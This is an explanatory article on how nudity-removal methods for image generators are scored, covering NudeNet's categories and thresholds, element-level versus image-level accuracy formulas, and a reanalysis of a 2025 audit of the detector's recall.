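# Image-level and element-level accuracy in tests of content removal from image generators

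## What an element-level score and an image-level score count

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. It is trained on vast collections of internet images, from which it also learns to produce things some people object to, such as pornography, the styles of living painters and the faces of real people. Content removal, also called machine unlearning or concept erasure, means changing a trained generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The base model is the generator before the change, usually Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose weights anyone can download.

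Researchers work on the model itself largely because its weights are often public. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that the first Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, which anyone with the code can switch off. Its makers then removed explicit images from the training data for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train and still produced nudity. Removal methods need far less computing time. ESD, the method in that paper, trains a copy of the generator to steer away from what it would normally produce for the word "nudity". Other methods use a formula to rewrite a few weight matrices, or cut out the neurons that respond most to the concept. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists run times for ten methods, ranging from 40 seconds to seven hours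 on a single graphics card.

Liu and colleagues set two requirements for successful removal, forgetting and preservation. Forgetting means that, on a prompt for the removed concept, the new model shares no output with the base model. Preservation means that, on every other prompt, the new model produces only what the base model could have produced, or something close to it. Nobody can check either requirement over all possible images, so researchers generate a few hundred or a few thousand and run an automatic detector over them. What follows covers only forgetting and how the detector's findings are combined into one score.

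### NudeNet and I2P

The usual detector for nudity is notAI-tech's open-source *NudeNet*. It returns a list of findings for each picture, and each finding has a category, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a box marking its location. The current version has 18 categories. Nine are exposed body parts: female breast, male breast, female genitalia, male genitalia, buttocks, anus, belly, feet and armpits. Seven are covered parts, such as covered buttocks, and the other two are male face and female face.

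Papers that measure nudity don't count faces or covered body parts, and many also leave out exposed bellies, feet and armpits. Liu and colleagues count six categories (female and male breasts, female and male genitalia, buttocks, and anus), while Gandikota and colleagues count all nine exposed categories. The choice of categories affects any total.

Two papers that both name NudeNet may also have used different detectors. The release list in piwheels' *nudenet* dates the last version 2 release to February 2021 and the first version 3 release to September 2023. Version 2 of notAI-tech's *NudeNet* had 16 categories, with the same nine exposed parts but only five covered ones, and was trained on 160,000 images labelled by software. It also came with a separate classifier that gives the whole picture a probability of being "safe" or "unsafe" without identifying body parts. That classifier can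 support only an image-level score, while the detector can support either an image-level or an element-level score.

A finding counts only if its confidence is above a threshold that the tester picks. *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.6, to match the earlier methods it compares against. That number may be a default carried over from older software, since an unofficial fork of NudeNet version 2, shown on Socket's *NudeNetUpdated* page, drops everything below 0.6 by default. An evaluation script on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and code, uses 0.2.

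The choice of threshold can change whether a picture is recorded as clean. For one picture, NudeNet's page lists an exposed belly (0.851), a female face (0.803), two exposed female breasts (0.796 and 0.771), exposed armpits (0.701) and exposed female genitalia (0.680). At a threshold of 0.6, all six count. At 0.7, the genitalia drop out. At 0.8, only the belly and face remain, and a tester using the six-category list would record the picture as clean.

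The prompts most often come from Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues put together for Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers the generator away from unwanted content during generation. I2P contains 4,703 prompts that real people wrote and that tend to produce inappropriate images. They cover hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity, and many never mention nudity. I2P is therefore a useful test, because a removal method that only blocks the word "nude" will do badly on it.

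Most I2P prompts yield no nudity even from the base model. Gandikota and colleagues generated one image per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and NudeNet detected exposed parts in 796 of the 4,703 images, or 17%. After ESD, the count fell to 134 images, just under 3%. Deng and colleagues used the same prompts but counted body parts rather than images.

### Boxes and image-category pairs

An element is one exposed body part of a listed category. That sounds clear enough until somebody has to count.

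One way to count elements is to count boxes. The picture on NudeNet's page has three boxes that fall under the six-category list, two for breasts and one for genitalia. The other way is to ask one yes-or-no question per category, such as whether the image shows an exposed female breast. Each such question is an image-category pair. The same picture then has two elements, because one question covers both breasts. The two counts can therefore differ even when only one person is in view.

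Counting boxes and counting pairs give different results more often when an image shows two people, and the difference starts to affect error counts too. Suppose an image shows two people from behind, both with exposed buttocks, and the detector finds one of them. It has found one element of two if we count boxes. If we count pairs, it has found everything, because it correctly answered yes to "are exposed buttocks visible?", and the missed person doesn't count as an error.

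Pairs have a practical advantage because their number is fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues checked NudeNet by hand on sets of 300 images with six categories, which makes 1,800 decisions per set whatever the images contain. Boxes have no such total, because there is no way to count the boxes an image does not have. Any score that gives credit for correctly reporting that a category is absent therefore needs pairs, so the formulas below use them.

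### The formulas

Suppose a test has $N$ images and $C$ categories. Let $y_{ic}=1$ if image $i$ really shows category $c$, and 0 if it does not. Let $d_{ic}=1$ if the detector outputs at least one box of category $c$ in image $i$ above the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Each score for the detector adds up these two tables of zeros and ones in a different way.

Element recall is the share of the elements present that the detector finds:

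$$R_{\text{element}}=\frac{\sum_{i,c} y_{ic}\,d_{ic}}{\sum_{i,c} y_{ic}}$$

To count boxes instead, put the number of body parts with a matching box on top and the number of body parts present underneath.

Accuracy over image-category pairs is the share of all yes-or-no decisions that the detector gets right, including every correct "no":

$$A_{\text{pair}}=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i,c}\mathbf{1}(d_{ic}=y_{ic})$$

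Here $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

Both of these are element-level scores. An image-level score gives each image one verdict, and the usual way to reach it is the at-least-one rule: an image counts as nude if the detector finds one or more listed elements. Let $S$ be the set of images that really are nude, $|S|$ of them. Image-level recall under the rule is

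$$R_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\max_{c} d_{ic}$$

The maximum is 1 if any category is 1. The sum does not include $y_{ic}$, so an image that shows only breasts still passes if the detector reports only buttocks.

A stricter rule passes an image only if the detector finds every element in it:

$$R_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\;\min_{c:\,y_{ic}=1} d_{ic}$$

A separate measure, the false-positive rate, counts false alarms. At element level, it is the share of absent elements that the detector reports, $\sum(1-y_{ic})\,d_{ic}\,/\sum(1-y_{ic})$. At image level, it is the share of clean images in which the detector reports any element. The image-level rate will nearly always be higher. If each of six categories independently gave a false alarm 1% of the time, almost 6% of clean images would get at least one.

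A prompt-level score goes one step further up. The tester draws several images from each prompt and gives the prompt a single verdict. With $Q$ prompts, $K$ images per prompt, and $d_{qkc}$ for the finding in image $k$ of prompt $q$, the prompt-level failure rate is

$$F_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\;\max_{k}\,\max_{c} d_{qkc}$$

The prompt-level rate applies the at-least-one rule across both body parts and images, so it rises quickly with $K$, the number of images per prompt, and means little unless $K$ is reported. If each image had a 10% chance of showing nudity, independently of the others, the prompt-level rate for ten images per prompt would be $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Real prompts differ in how readily they produce nudity, which lowers the rate somewhat, but it can't fall below the share of single images that fail.

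### One detector, four scores

This example uses four nude images and the six-category list. No category appears twice in one image, so the number of boxes equals the number of image-category pairs. The detector produces no false positives.

| Image | Elements present | Elements found | At least one found | All found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| B | 2 | 0 | no | no |
| C | 3 | 1 | yes | no |
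| D | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The detector finds every element in one of the four images, so it scores 25% under the all-found rule. It finds at least one element in two of the four, so it scores 50% under the at-least-one rule. It finds 3 of the 8 elements, an element recall of 37.5%. Its only errors are the five elements it missed, so it gets 19 of the $4\times6=24$ image-category pairs right, or 79%.

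So a researcher could report 25% or 79% for the same detector on the same four pictures, and neither number would be false.

The 79% is the least trustworthy of these scores. Sixteen of the 24 pairs are categories that the image does not show, and a detector gets those right by not reporting them. A detector that never reported anything would score 16 out of 24, or 67%, even though all the images show nudity. Longer lists inflate the score further. Adding three categories that none of the four images shows would raise the 79% to 31 out of 36, or 86%, though the detector would have found nothing new.

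The order of the other three scores depends partly on the example. With no false alarms, the all-found score can't exceed the at-least-one score, since any image where the detector finds every element also counts as one where it finds at least one. Element recall can be higher or lower than both. Suppose one image has five elements and another has one. If the detector finds only the five in the first image, element recall is 83%, and if it finds only the one in the second, element recall is 17%. Both image-level scores are 50% in either case. Element recall differs because it gives the first image five times the weight of the second, while the image-level scores weight them equally.

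The right score for a tester depends on what happens after detection. A website that blocks any picture containing nudity needs only one detection per picture, so the at-least-one score is the right one. NudeNet can also censor the parts it finds, but any part it misses stays visible. Somebody who relies on that function should look at element recall or, better, the all-found score.

### Lenient for the detector, strict for the removal method

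People use the at-least-one rule for two different jobs, and it behaves in opposite ways in each.

To test a detector, the tester collects images that a person has confirmed contain nudity and counts how many the detector catches. An image counts as caught if the detector finds at least one exposed part, even if it misses three others. Liu and colleagues test NudeNet this way. They define overall accuracy as "the proportion of nudity images where at least one nudity element was detected", which is the same as $R_{\text{any}}$. They rightly call this criterion lenient, yet NudeNet still failed on a good share of their images.

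When the job is to test a removal method, the images come from the altered generator and the tester hopes the detector will find nothing. The formula hardly changes:

$$F_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{c} d_{ic}$$

The image-level score sums over all generated images, and a high value means the removal method failed more often. An image counts as a failure if even one element remains, no matter how many others the method removed. The Hugging Face script applies this rule by classifying an image as nude if any of the six categories scores above 0.2. This is a strict test of the removal method, and the low threshold makes it stricter.

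Suppose a base model shows four elements in each of four images, 16 in all, and that after removal the same prompts and random seeds produce the four images in the table, which show 8 in all. If we ignore detector errors, the element count has halved, but the image count is unchanged because all four images are still nude. A paper would report a 50% reduction if it counted body parts and no reduction if it counted images. The image count is more useful for judging whether a generator is safe for children, while the element count is more useful for judging whether a method has any effect at all.

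When the detector does the scoring, it finds something in only two of the four images, so the measured failure rate is 50% when the true rate is 100%. The same two blind spots that halved the detector's score in its own test make the removal method look better here. False alarms have the opposite effect. When every image contains nudity, they don't lower the detector's score under the at-least-one rule, and they can even raise it, as the breasts-and-buttocks case showed. But on the output of a removal method, a single false alarm makes a clean image count as a failure.

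Gandikota and colleagues note that NudeNet produces more false positives for male genitalia than for other body parts. After checking those detections by hand, they concluded that ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion had both removed that category completely.

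## The 2025 audit of NudeNet on images known to show nudity

Gandikota and colleagues hand-checked NudeNet's findings for one body part. Liu and colleagues tested the detector on images whose contents they already knew. Their first test used thousands of images, half of which showed nudity, and their second used 300 obvious nudes from each of three sources. NudeNet missed a large share of the nude images in both tests, though the exact share has to be calculated from the results.

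### Equal numbers of nude and benign images

The first test used images from three sources. The test set of the NudeNet project's image collection supplied 3,800 nude and 3,800 benign pictures. LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, supplied 1,000 of each. Liu and colleagues generated the remaining 4,000 of each with the base model. They had ChatGPT write prompts such as "a naked man standing under a waterfall", and removed the word for nudity for the benign half.

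An image counted as nude if NudeNet found at least one of the six listed parts. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged images that are nude. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Source | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Benign images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's own data | 74.68% | 98.96% | 49.89% | 0.5% |
| LAION | 75.18% | 98.65% | 51.07% | 0.7% |
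| Stable Diffusion | 78.31% | 99.58% | 56.86% | 0.2% |

So NudeNet missed half the nude images from its own project and still got an accuracy of 75%. The benign half of the set explains this. When nude and benign images are equally common, accuracy is the plain average of two shares, the nude images caught and the benign images left alone:

$$A=\frac{R_{\text{any}}+(1-f)}{2}$$

Here $f$ is the false-positive rate. For NudeNet's own data, this gives $(49.89+99.47)/2=74.68$. Almost 50 of those 75 points come from correctly not flagging benign images. A program that never flagged anything would still score exactly 50%, so NudeNet's 75% is about halfway between the scores of a useless detector and a perfect one.

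The accuracy also depends on the share of images that show nudity. With no change in its ability to detect nudity, the same detector would score 94.5% if only one image in ten were nude and 49.9% if all of them were.

Liu and colleagues ran two other tools on the same sets, and the results show the problem with accuracy more clearly. Q16, which labels a picture as harmful or harmless without naming what is in it, caught only 5.78% of the generated nudes, yet its accuracy was 52.51%. The other tool used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to decide whether each image was closer to "nude" or to "properly dressed". Its accuracy on the generated images was 77.92%, almost the same as NudeNet's 78.31%.

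The two detectors had nearly equal scores but made opposite kinds of errors. CLIP caught 99.4% of the nude images but also flagged about 44% of the benign ones, while NudeNet flagged almost no benign images but missed 43% of the nude ones. A researcher who used CLIP to grade a removal method would count many benign images as failures, and one who used NudeNet would miss nearly half of the real failures.

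Liu and colleagues report no significant difference in NudeNet's performance across the three sources. But its recall was seven points lower on its own data than on the generated images, and with this many images, chance alone would move either figure by only about 1.6 points. Oddly, NudeNet performed worse on its own data than on either of the other two sources.

Some of the misses may not be detector errors. Liu and colleagues sort the generated images by prompt. They describe their data as manually selected, but if they kept any picture in which the waterfall hides everything on the list, that picture counted as a miss even though it showed nothing for NudeNet to detect.

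### Three hundred obvious nudes from each source

The second test, in the paper's appendix, largely removes that doubt. Liu and colleagues picked 300 easily recognisable nude images from each source and checked NudeNet's output by hand for each of the six categories. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two are calculated from their data.

| Source | At least one part found | Missed decisions | False decisions | Decisions right | All six right |
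|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's own data | 68.00% | 21.06% | 0.11% | 78.8% | 27.3% |
| LAION | 58.00% | 24.78% | 0.11% | 75.1% | 21.0% |
| Stable Diffusion | 73.33% | 11.94% | 0.72% | 87.3% | 48.3% |

In the first column, NudeNet found nothing in 96 of the 300 images from its own data, 126 of the LAION images and 80 of the generated images. People had chosen these images because the nudity was easy to see.

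The calculated columns are a reconstruction. They assume that each source contributed 300 images times six categories, or 1,800 yes-or-no decisions. Liu and colleagues mention "1,800 detected items" without spelling out the multiplication. They do give the number of wrong decisions per source (381, 448 and 228), and dividing each by 1,800 gives the missed and false percentages added together. The accuracy over image-category pairs is whatever remains:

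$$A_{\text{pair}}=1-\frac{381}{1800}=78.8\%$$

The same sum gives 75.1% for LAION and 87.3% for the generated images.

A bar chart in the appendix supports the reconstruction. It sorts the images by how many of their six decisions were wrong, and the copy of the paper on Liu's website retains the value of each bar. For NudeNet's own data, 82 images had no wrong decision, 119 had one, 56 had two, 24 had three, 17 had four and 2 had five. These add up to 300 images and 381 wrong decisions, as expected. The bars for the other two sources also add up to the expected totals.

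The chart also rules out one reading of Liu and colleagues' description of the 300 as nude images "paired with benign samples", namely that half of them were benign. Only two of the decisions on NudeNet's own data were false alarms, so if 150 of those images had been benign, at least 148 would have had no wrong decision, but only 82 images did.

### Why the stricter-looking score is higher

The share of decisions that NudeNet got right is 11 to 17 points higher than its score under the at-least-one rule, even though that rule sounds much easier to meet because it requires finding only one body part per picture. Liu and colleagues call the rule lenient.

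The difference comes from body parts that aren't in the picture, which NudeNet gets right by reporting nothing. If it detects nothing in an image that shows only exposed buttocks, it fails on that image under the at-least-one rule but is correct on five of the six image-category pairs.

The 21.06% in the table is the number of misses, 379, divided by all 1,800 decisions, including those about body parts the image doesn't show. It would equal the share of visible body parts that NudeNet missed only if each of the 300 images showed all six categories, including both male and female genitalia.

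The real miss rate depends on how many listed parts the images show, and the audit doesn't give that total. If the pictures from NudeNet's own data show an average of two each, they show 600 in all, and NudeNet missed 63% of them. If the average is three, it missed 42%.

The miss rate also has an upper limit. NudeNet found something in 204 of these images, and at most two of its findings were false, so it found at least 202 real parts. It missed another 379, so the images show at least 581 parts and the miss rate can't be above 65%. The same reasoning gives upper limits of 72% for LAION and 51% for the generated images. If the images in NudeNet's own data average no more than three parts each, the true miss rate for that data is between 42% and 65%, or two to three times the 21% in the table.

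The appendix also breaks the misses down by body part, and the denominator is a problem there too. The percentages appear to be shares of all 300 images, since the six for each source add up to roughly the right number of misses. NudeNet missed exposed buttocks in 33% of the images from its own data, 32% of those from LAION and 22% of the generated ones. For male genitalia the figures were 28%, 38% and 17%, for female breasts 24%, 25% and 10%, and for the anus 9%, 6% and 0%. The low figures for the anus don't show that NudeNet detects it well, because a body part that appears in few images can't be missed in many.

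The last column of the table uses the strictest measure, counting an image as correct only if all six decisions were right. This is slightly stricter than the all-found rule, which ignores false alarms. On NudeNet's own data, the detector got everything right in 82 images, found at least one listed part but made some mistake in 122, and found nothing in 96. Using it to blur body parts would have left something uncovered in roughly seven out of ten images.

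NudeNet found nothing in 80 of the generated images, but it made two or more wrong decisions on only 61. At least 19 of the 80 must therefore have shown a single listed part, which NudeNet missed.

### Reading the two tests side by side

The appendix compares two accuracy figures that measure different things. The 74.68% to 78.31% from the first test is the share of all images, benign ones included, that NudeNet classified correctly. The 68% to 73.33% for the easy images in the second test is the share of nude images in which it found at least one body part. Placed side by side, the figures make NudeNet appear to have done worse on an easier task. A note in the appendix wrongly applies the second definition to both figures. In the first test, that definition describes recall.

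The results make more sense when measured by recall, the share of nude images that NudeNet caught, instead of accuracy. Recall was higher for obvious nudity, though by less than one would hope. For images from NudeNet's own data, it rose from 49.9% in the first test to 68.0% on the easy ones. It rose from 51.1% to 58.0% for LAION and from 56.9% to 73.3% for the generated images.

The same passage contains a second error. The text gives the range on the easy images as 68% to 73.33%, but the table lists 58.00% for LAION. The table is probably right, because LAION also had the most missed decisions, and a detector that misses more parts will usually miss more whole images. But a LAION score of 68% would be a gain of 17 points over the first test, close to the gains of 18 and 16 points on the other two sources. The published figures don't show which is correct, so the LAION score is less certain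 than the other two.

Three hundred images is also a fairly small sample. The usual 95% margin for a share $p$ of $n$ images is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

That comes to about 5 points either way for the generated images and NudeNet's own data, and nearly 6 for LAION. The true at-least-one score on easy images could be 68% to 78% for the generated images, 63% to 73% for NudeNet's own data and 52% to 64% for LAION. The 5-point gap between the generated images and NudeNet's own could be due to chance, so the generated images may not have been easier. LAION scored too far below both for chance to explain the difference, provided the 58% is right.

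The margin of error accounts only for random sampling variation. Liu and colleagues chose these images because the nudity was obvious, and someone else using the same standard might have chosen an easier or harder set.

### The missing settings

The audit does not give the version, model size or confidence threshold it used for NudeNet. Its category names match those listed for the current release on notAI-tech's page, which suggests version 3. By default, that release installs the smaller of two models, which processes images at 320 pixels across. The larger model, which processes them at 640 pixels, is a separate download. The audit does not show whether the larger model would have detected more of the 300 nudes.

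The threshold matters at least as much, because lowering it makes the detector catch more nude images but also raise more false alarms. A detector that misses half the nude images and flags fewer than 1% of the benign ones seems to have a fairly strict threshold. A looser one might have missed far fewer nude images. Without knowing the threshold used in the audit, readers can't tell how far its figures apply to a paper that uses another setting.

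Other papers use different settings. *SHIFT* (2026) reports its full settings as version 3.4.2, the small model and a threshold of 0.6. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) applies the at-least-one rule at a threshold of 0.45. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.8, explaining that NudeNet raises too many false alarms at lower ones.

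That last choice is hard to reconcile with the audit, in which false alarms made up only 0.11% to 0.72% of decisions on the easy images and misses were far more common. If the same holds for the images in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance*, a threshold of 0.8 prevents some of the rare false alarms but adds to the misses. However, NudeNet may well raise more false alarms on stranger pictures, or at the low thresholds the paper refers to.

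*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses a vision-language judge as its main measure of nudity, citing studies of NudeNet's limits on synthetic images. The audit supports the general concern about NudeNet's accuracy but not the emphasis on synthetic images, because NudeNet scored highest on the generated images in both tests. The simple prompts used to generate those images may have raised its scores.

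### What the misses do to a comparison of removal methods

A detector that misses 43% of nude images makes every removal method look better than it is, but it doesn't necessarily change which method looks best. If one method leaves nudity in 20% of its images and another in 10%, and NudeNet detects 57% of the nude images from each, the measured rates are about 11% and 6%.

The ranking of methods can change if NudeNet detects a different share of the nudity for each one. Suppose one method leaves obvious nudity in 20% of its images, and NudeNet detects 73% of those. Another leaves less obvious nudity in 24%, and NudeNet detects 57% of those. The measured rates are then 14.6% and 13.7%, so the second method ranks better even though it leaves nudity in more images.

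The audit doesn't show whether this happens in practice, because all the generated images in its detector tests came from the base model. A removal method may well leave behind smaller, stranger or half-covered body parts, and NudeNet's recall on those could be higher or lower than 57%.

### MultClf, the proposed replacement

Liu and colleagues built a classifier, MultClf, to replace NudeNet. It keeps CLIP's image model unchanged and adds four small classifiers on top, one each for nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The nudity classifier labels each picture as a whole as nude or not. Its accuracy on the first test's three sets was 92.89%, 93.00% and 99.16%.

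Those accuracies are much higher than NudeNet's, but each combines misses and false alarms. The table below shows the two separately, as calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Source | Nude images missed by NudeNet | Nude images missed by MultClf | Benign images flagged by NudeNet | Benign images flagged by MultClf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's own data | 50.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 13.5% |
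| LAION | 48.9% | 7.6% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Stable Diffusion | 43.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

MultClf is much more accurate than NudeNet on the generated images. It misses about 40 of the 4,000 nude images, while NudeNet misses more than 1,700, and it raises only about 16 more false alarms. The gap in false alarms is larger on NudeNet's own data, where MultClf flags about 510 of the 3,800 benign pictures, compared with 20 for NudeNet.

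False alarms matter a lot when a removal method works well, because most of its images are clean. Suppose a method leaves nudity in 3% of its images. At the error rates from the generated set, NudeNet would flag about 1.9% of the images and MultClf about 3.6%, which is closer to the truth. At the error rates from NudeNet's own data, MultClf would flag 16%, nearly all of them clean. Which rates apply depends on what the tested images look like, and the many odd prompts in I2P don't much resemble simple requests, such as one for a man under a waterfall.

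The main weakness of the 99.16% score is that Liu and colleagues trained and tested MultClf on different images from the same three sources. The generated images in both sets came from the same base model and the same kind of prompt, with or without a word for nudity. The score therefore doesn't show how well MultClf would do on a different generator's images, or on the damaged and half-dressed figures that a removal method can produce. NudeNet was not trained this way on the LAION and generated images, so the comparison on those images favors MultClf. The training data is also unbalanced, since 380,000 of the 420,000 nudity training images came from NudeNet's collection.

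MultClf doesn't locate or name body parts, so it can be used only for an image-level score, like the classifier that came with NudeNet version 2.

Liu and colleagues then used MultClf to grade ten removal methods, and most did well on nudity. They give no NudeNet scores for the same images, so their results don't show whether replacing NudeNet with MultClf changed the ranking of the methods. They also ran a separate detector for people and found that Receler produced no recognisable person in up to 38.58% of cases. Any image-level nudity score will count an image with no person in it as a success, so a method can score well by failing to generate people.

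## Why a detector can miss whole images when one element would be enough

In the 2025 audit, NudeNet found nothing in 27% to 42% of the images that people had picked for their obvious nudity. These rates are surprising because an image with several exposed parts gives a detector several chances to pass the at-least-one rule. A detector that finds half of all exposed parts, for example, should rarely miss all three in an image that shows three.

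Suppose the detector finds each visible part with probability $e$, its element recall, and that missing one part doesn't make it more likely to miss another in the same picture. It then misses all $k$ parts with probability $(1-e)^k$, so the chance of at least one hit is

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-e)^k$$

| Element recall | 1 part visible | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% |
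| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 70% | 70% | 91% | 97% | 99% |

An image-level score can stay low because the images show only one or two listed parts, because the detector is poor at finding parts in general, or because its misses cluster in the same images. For example, if ten images have three parts each, and a detector finds every part in five of them and none in the other five, its element recall is 50%. The formula predicts hits in 88% of images at that recall, but the detector gets hits in only 50%. Such clustering is plausible because poor lighting or an odd painting style affects every part of a picture at once.

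### Applying the formula to the audit

Liu and colleagues' results imply that NudeNet missed 379 parts in the 300 easy images from its own data and found at least one part in 204 of those images. The formula also needs the average number of listed parts per image, which has to be assumed. If the average is two, NudeNet found 221 of 600 parts, or 37%. The table repeats the calculation for an average of three and for the other two sources, where NudeNet missed 446 parts (LAION) and 215 parts (generated images).

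| Source | Assumed parts per image | Element recall | Predicted hits | Observed hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's own data | 2 | 37% | 60% | 68% |
| NudeNet's own data | 3 | 58% | 93% | 68% |
| LAION | 2 | impossible | – | 58% |
| LAION | 3 | 50% | 88% | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion | 2 | 64% | 87% | 73% |
| Stable Diffusion | 3 | 76% | 99% | 73% |

The LAION images must average more than two parts each. With an average of two, the detector would have found only 154 parts, too few for the 174 images in which it found at least one.

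On NudeNet's own data, whether NudeNet did better or worse than the formula predicts depends heavily on the assumed average number of parts per image. At two parts per image, it did better, and its 221 finds would have to be spread over 204 images, barely more than one per image. At three, it did 25 points worse. The prediction matches the observed score at about 2.15 parts per image for this data, 2.2 for LAION and 1.6 for the generated images. Above those averages, the formula predicts a higher score than NudeNet achieved.

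The appendix's bar chart shows that the number of parts varies from image to image, although it doesn't give the average, because it counts wrong decisions per image and not the parts present. When NudeNet finds nothing in an image, it makes one wrong decision for each listed part, and this happened in 96 images from its own data. If every image showed exactly two parts, at least 96 images would have two wrong decisions, but the chart has only 56. The same reasoning rules out three parts in every image, because only 24 images have three wrong decisions.

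Uneven counts lower the prediction, because a sixth visible part adds much less to the chance of a hit than a second one does. With an average of three, counts are most uneven when 180 images show one category each and 120 show all six. Even then, the formula predicts hits in 75% of the images from NudeNet's own data, 70% of those from LAION and 86% of the generated ones. All three predictions are above the observed scores, so if the images average three parts, uneven counts alone don't explain the result. For LAION, this conclusion relies on the 58% in the audit's table. If the 68% in its text is right, extreme unevenness would almost explain the score.

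A woman facing the camera shows at most two of the six categories, and somebody seen from behind may show just one. An average of three is therefore plausible for pornography with couples but seems high for the generated images, whose prompts name a single person. An average between 1.6 and two is more likely there, and at that level the formula needs little or no clustering. The chart shows too few wrong decisions for the 80 generated images in which NudeNet found nothing to average more than 1.9 listed parts each. So having few parts to find probably explains a good share of those misses.

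The formula also assumes that every body part is equally easy to find. If difficulty varies within a picture, the chance of at least one hit goes up, because an easy part can make up for a hard one. But the overall score goes down if some pictures show only hard parts. For example, a person seen from behind may show only buttocks, which NudeNet missed more often than female breasts in all three sources. Such pictures could account for many of the missed images, but the audit doesn't list the missed categories for each image.

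### Pooled recall and per-image recall

Element recall can exceed the at-least-one score because it pools the parts from all images. In the earlier example, the detector found all five parts in one image and missed the only part in another, so element recall was 83% and the at-least-one score was 50%.

The alternative is to work out recall separately for each image and then take the average, which here gives $(100\%+0\%)/2=50\%$. If image $i$ shows $k_i$ parts and the detector finds a share $r_i$ of them, the two versions are related by

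$$R_{\text{element}}=\bar r+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(k_i,r_i)}{\bar k}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average recall per image and $\bar k$ is the average number of parts. The covariance is positive when the detector has higher recall on images with more parts. In the two-image example, the covariance is 1 and $\bar k$ is 3, which accounts for the 33-point gap.

The at-least-one score can't be lower than the per-image average, because any image with nonzero recall counts as a full hit. Pooled recall can exceed the at-least-one score only if the detector does better on images with more parts. This may have happened in the audit. If the easy generated images show more than about 2.7 parts each, NudeNet's pooled recall on them is above its 73% image-level score. A researcher who saw only the pooled figure would overestimate how many nude images the detector catches.

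### Tested causes and likely ones

Image noise is one cause that researchers have measured directly. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that NudeNet's confidence on generated images fell as random noise was added, from 0.77 on clean images to 0.68 at a noise level of 0.05, 0.51 at 0.10 and 0.25 at 0.15. The paper calls NudeNet highly resilient to moderate distortion, which is fair if the threshold is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, even the lowest noise level tested would push a typical detection below the threshold.

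Some papers set the threshold close to or above the clean-image confidence of 0.77. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses 0.75 and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses 0.8, while *VisualErase* (2026) uses only 0.45. The noise figures don't translate directly into missed images, because the confidence for individual images varies around them. *RISE* (2026) measures the trade-off for a different tool, a vision-language judge of graphic violence, whose recall fell from 75% to 55% when the threshold rose to 0.8. Noise covers the whole picture, so it can lower the confidence of every part at once and cause several parts to be missed together. But NudeNet could react differently to the malformed bodies that an altered generator may produce than it does to random grain.

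Excluding categories also gives the detector fewer chances to flag an image. *ScaleErasure* (2026), which works with a different type of generator from Stable Diffusion, counts nine exposed categories on I2P. Armpits, bellies and feet account for 711 of the base model's 1,042 findings, so a tester using the six-category list would ignore 68% of them. Many of those findings probably come from pictures that nobody would call nude, so ignoring them is sensible. But if NudeNet misses a person's breasts and finds only the belly, the image then counts as clean. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* uses only four categories and leaves out buttocks and male breasts, so an image of bare buttocks counts as clean even if NudeNet detects them with full confidence.

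*UnsafeBench* (2024) reports a controlled test of how art style and grid layouts affect image classifiers. The researchers started with 40 realistic photographs, half sexual and half violent, that the classifiers had identified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each photo as an oil painting at six strengths, and also arranged copies into grids of four, nine and sixteen. After they removed cases where repainting had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. The classifiers' accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger and the grids grew larger.

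This is decent evidence that style and layout matter, but the test probably exaggerates the effect. The classifiers had classified all the original images correctly, so they could only do as well or worse on the variations. The sample is also small, and only its sexual images test NudeNet.

*UnsafeBench* and the audit differ on whether generated images are harder for a detector than photographs. Both report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. NudeNet scored 0.650 on real sexual images and 0.596 on generated ones in *UnsafeBench*, but 0.673 on LAION images and 0.729 on generated ones in the audit. But *UnsafeBench* took its generated images from Lexica, a site that collects generated pictures and their prompts, and many were artistic or arranged in grids, while the audit used simple prompts for a naked person in a plain setting. So the difficulty of detection may well depend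 on the style of the picture, and very little on whether a camera or a generator produced it.

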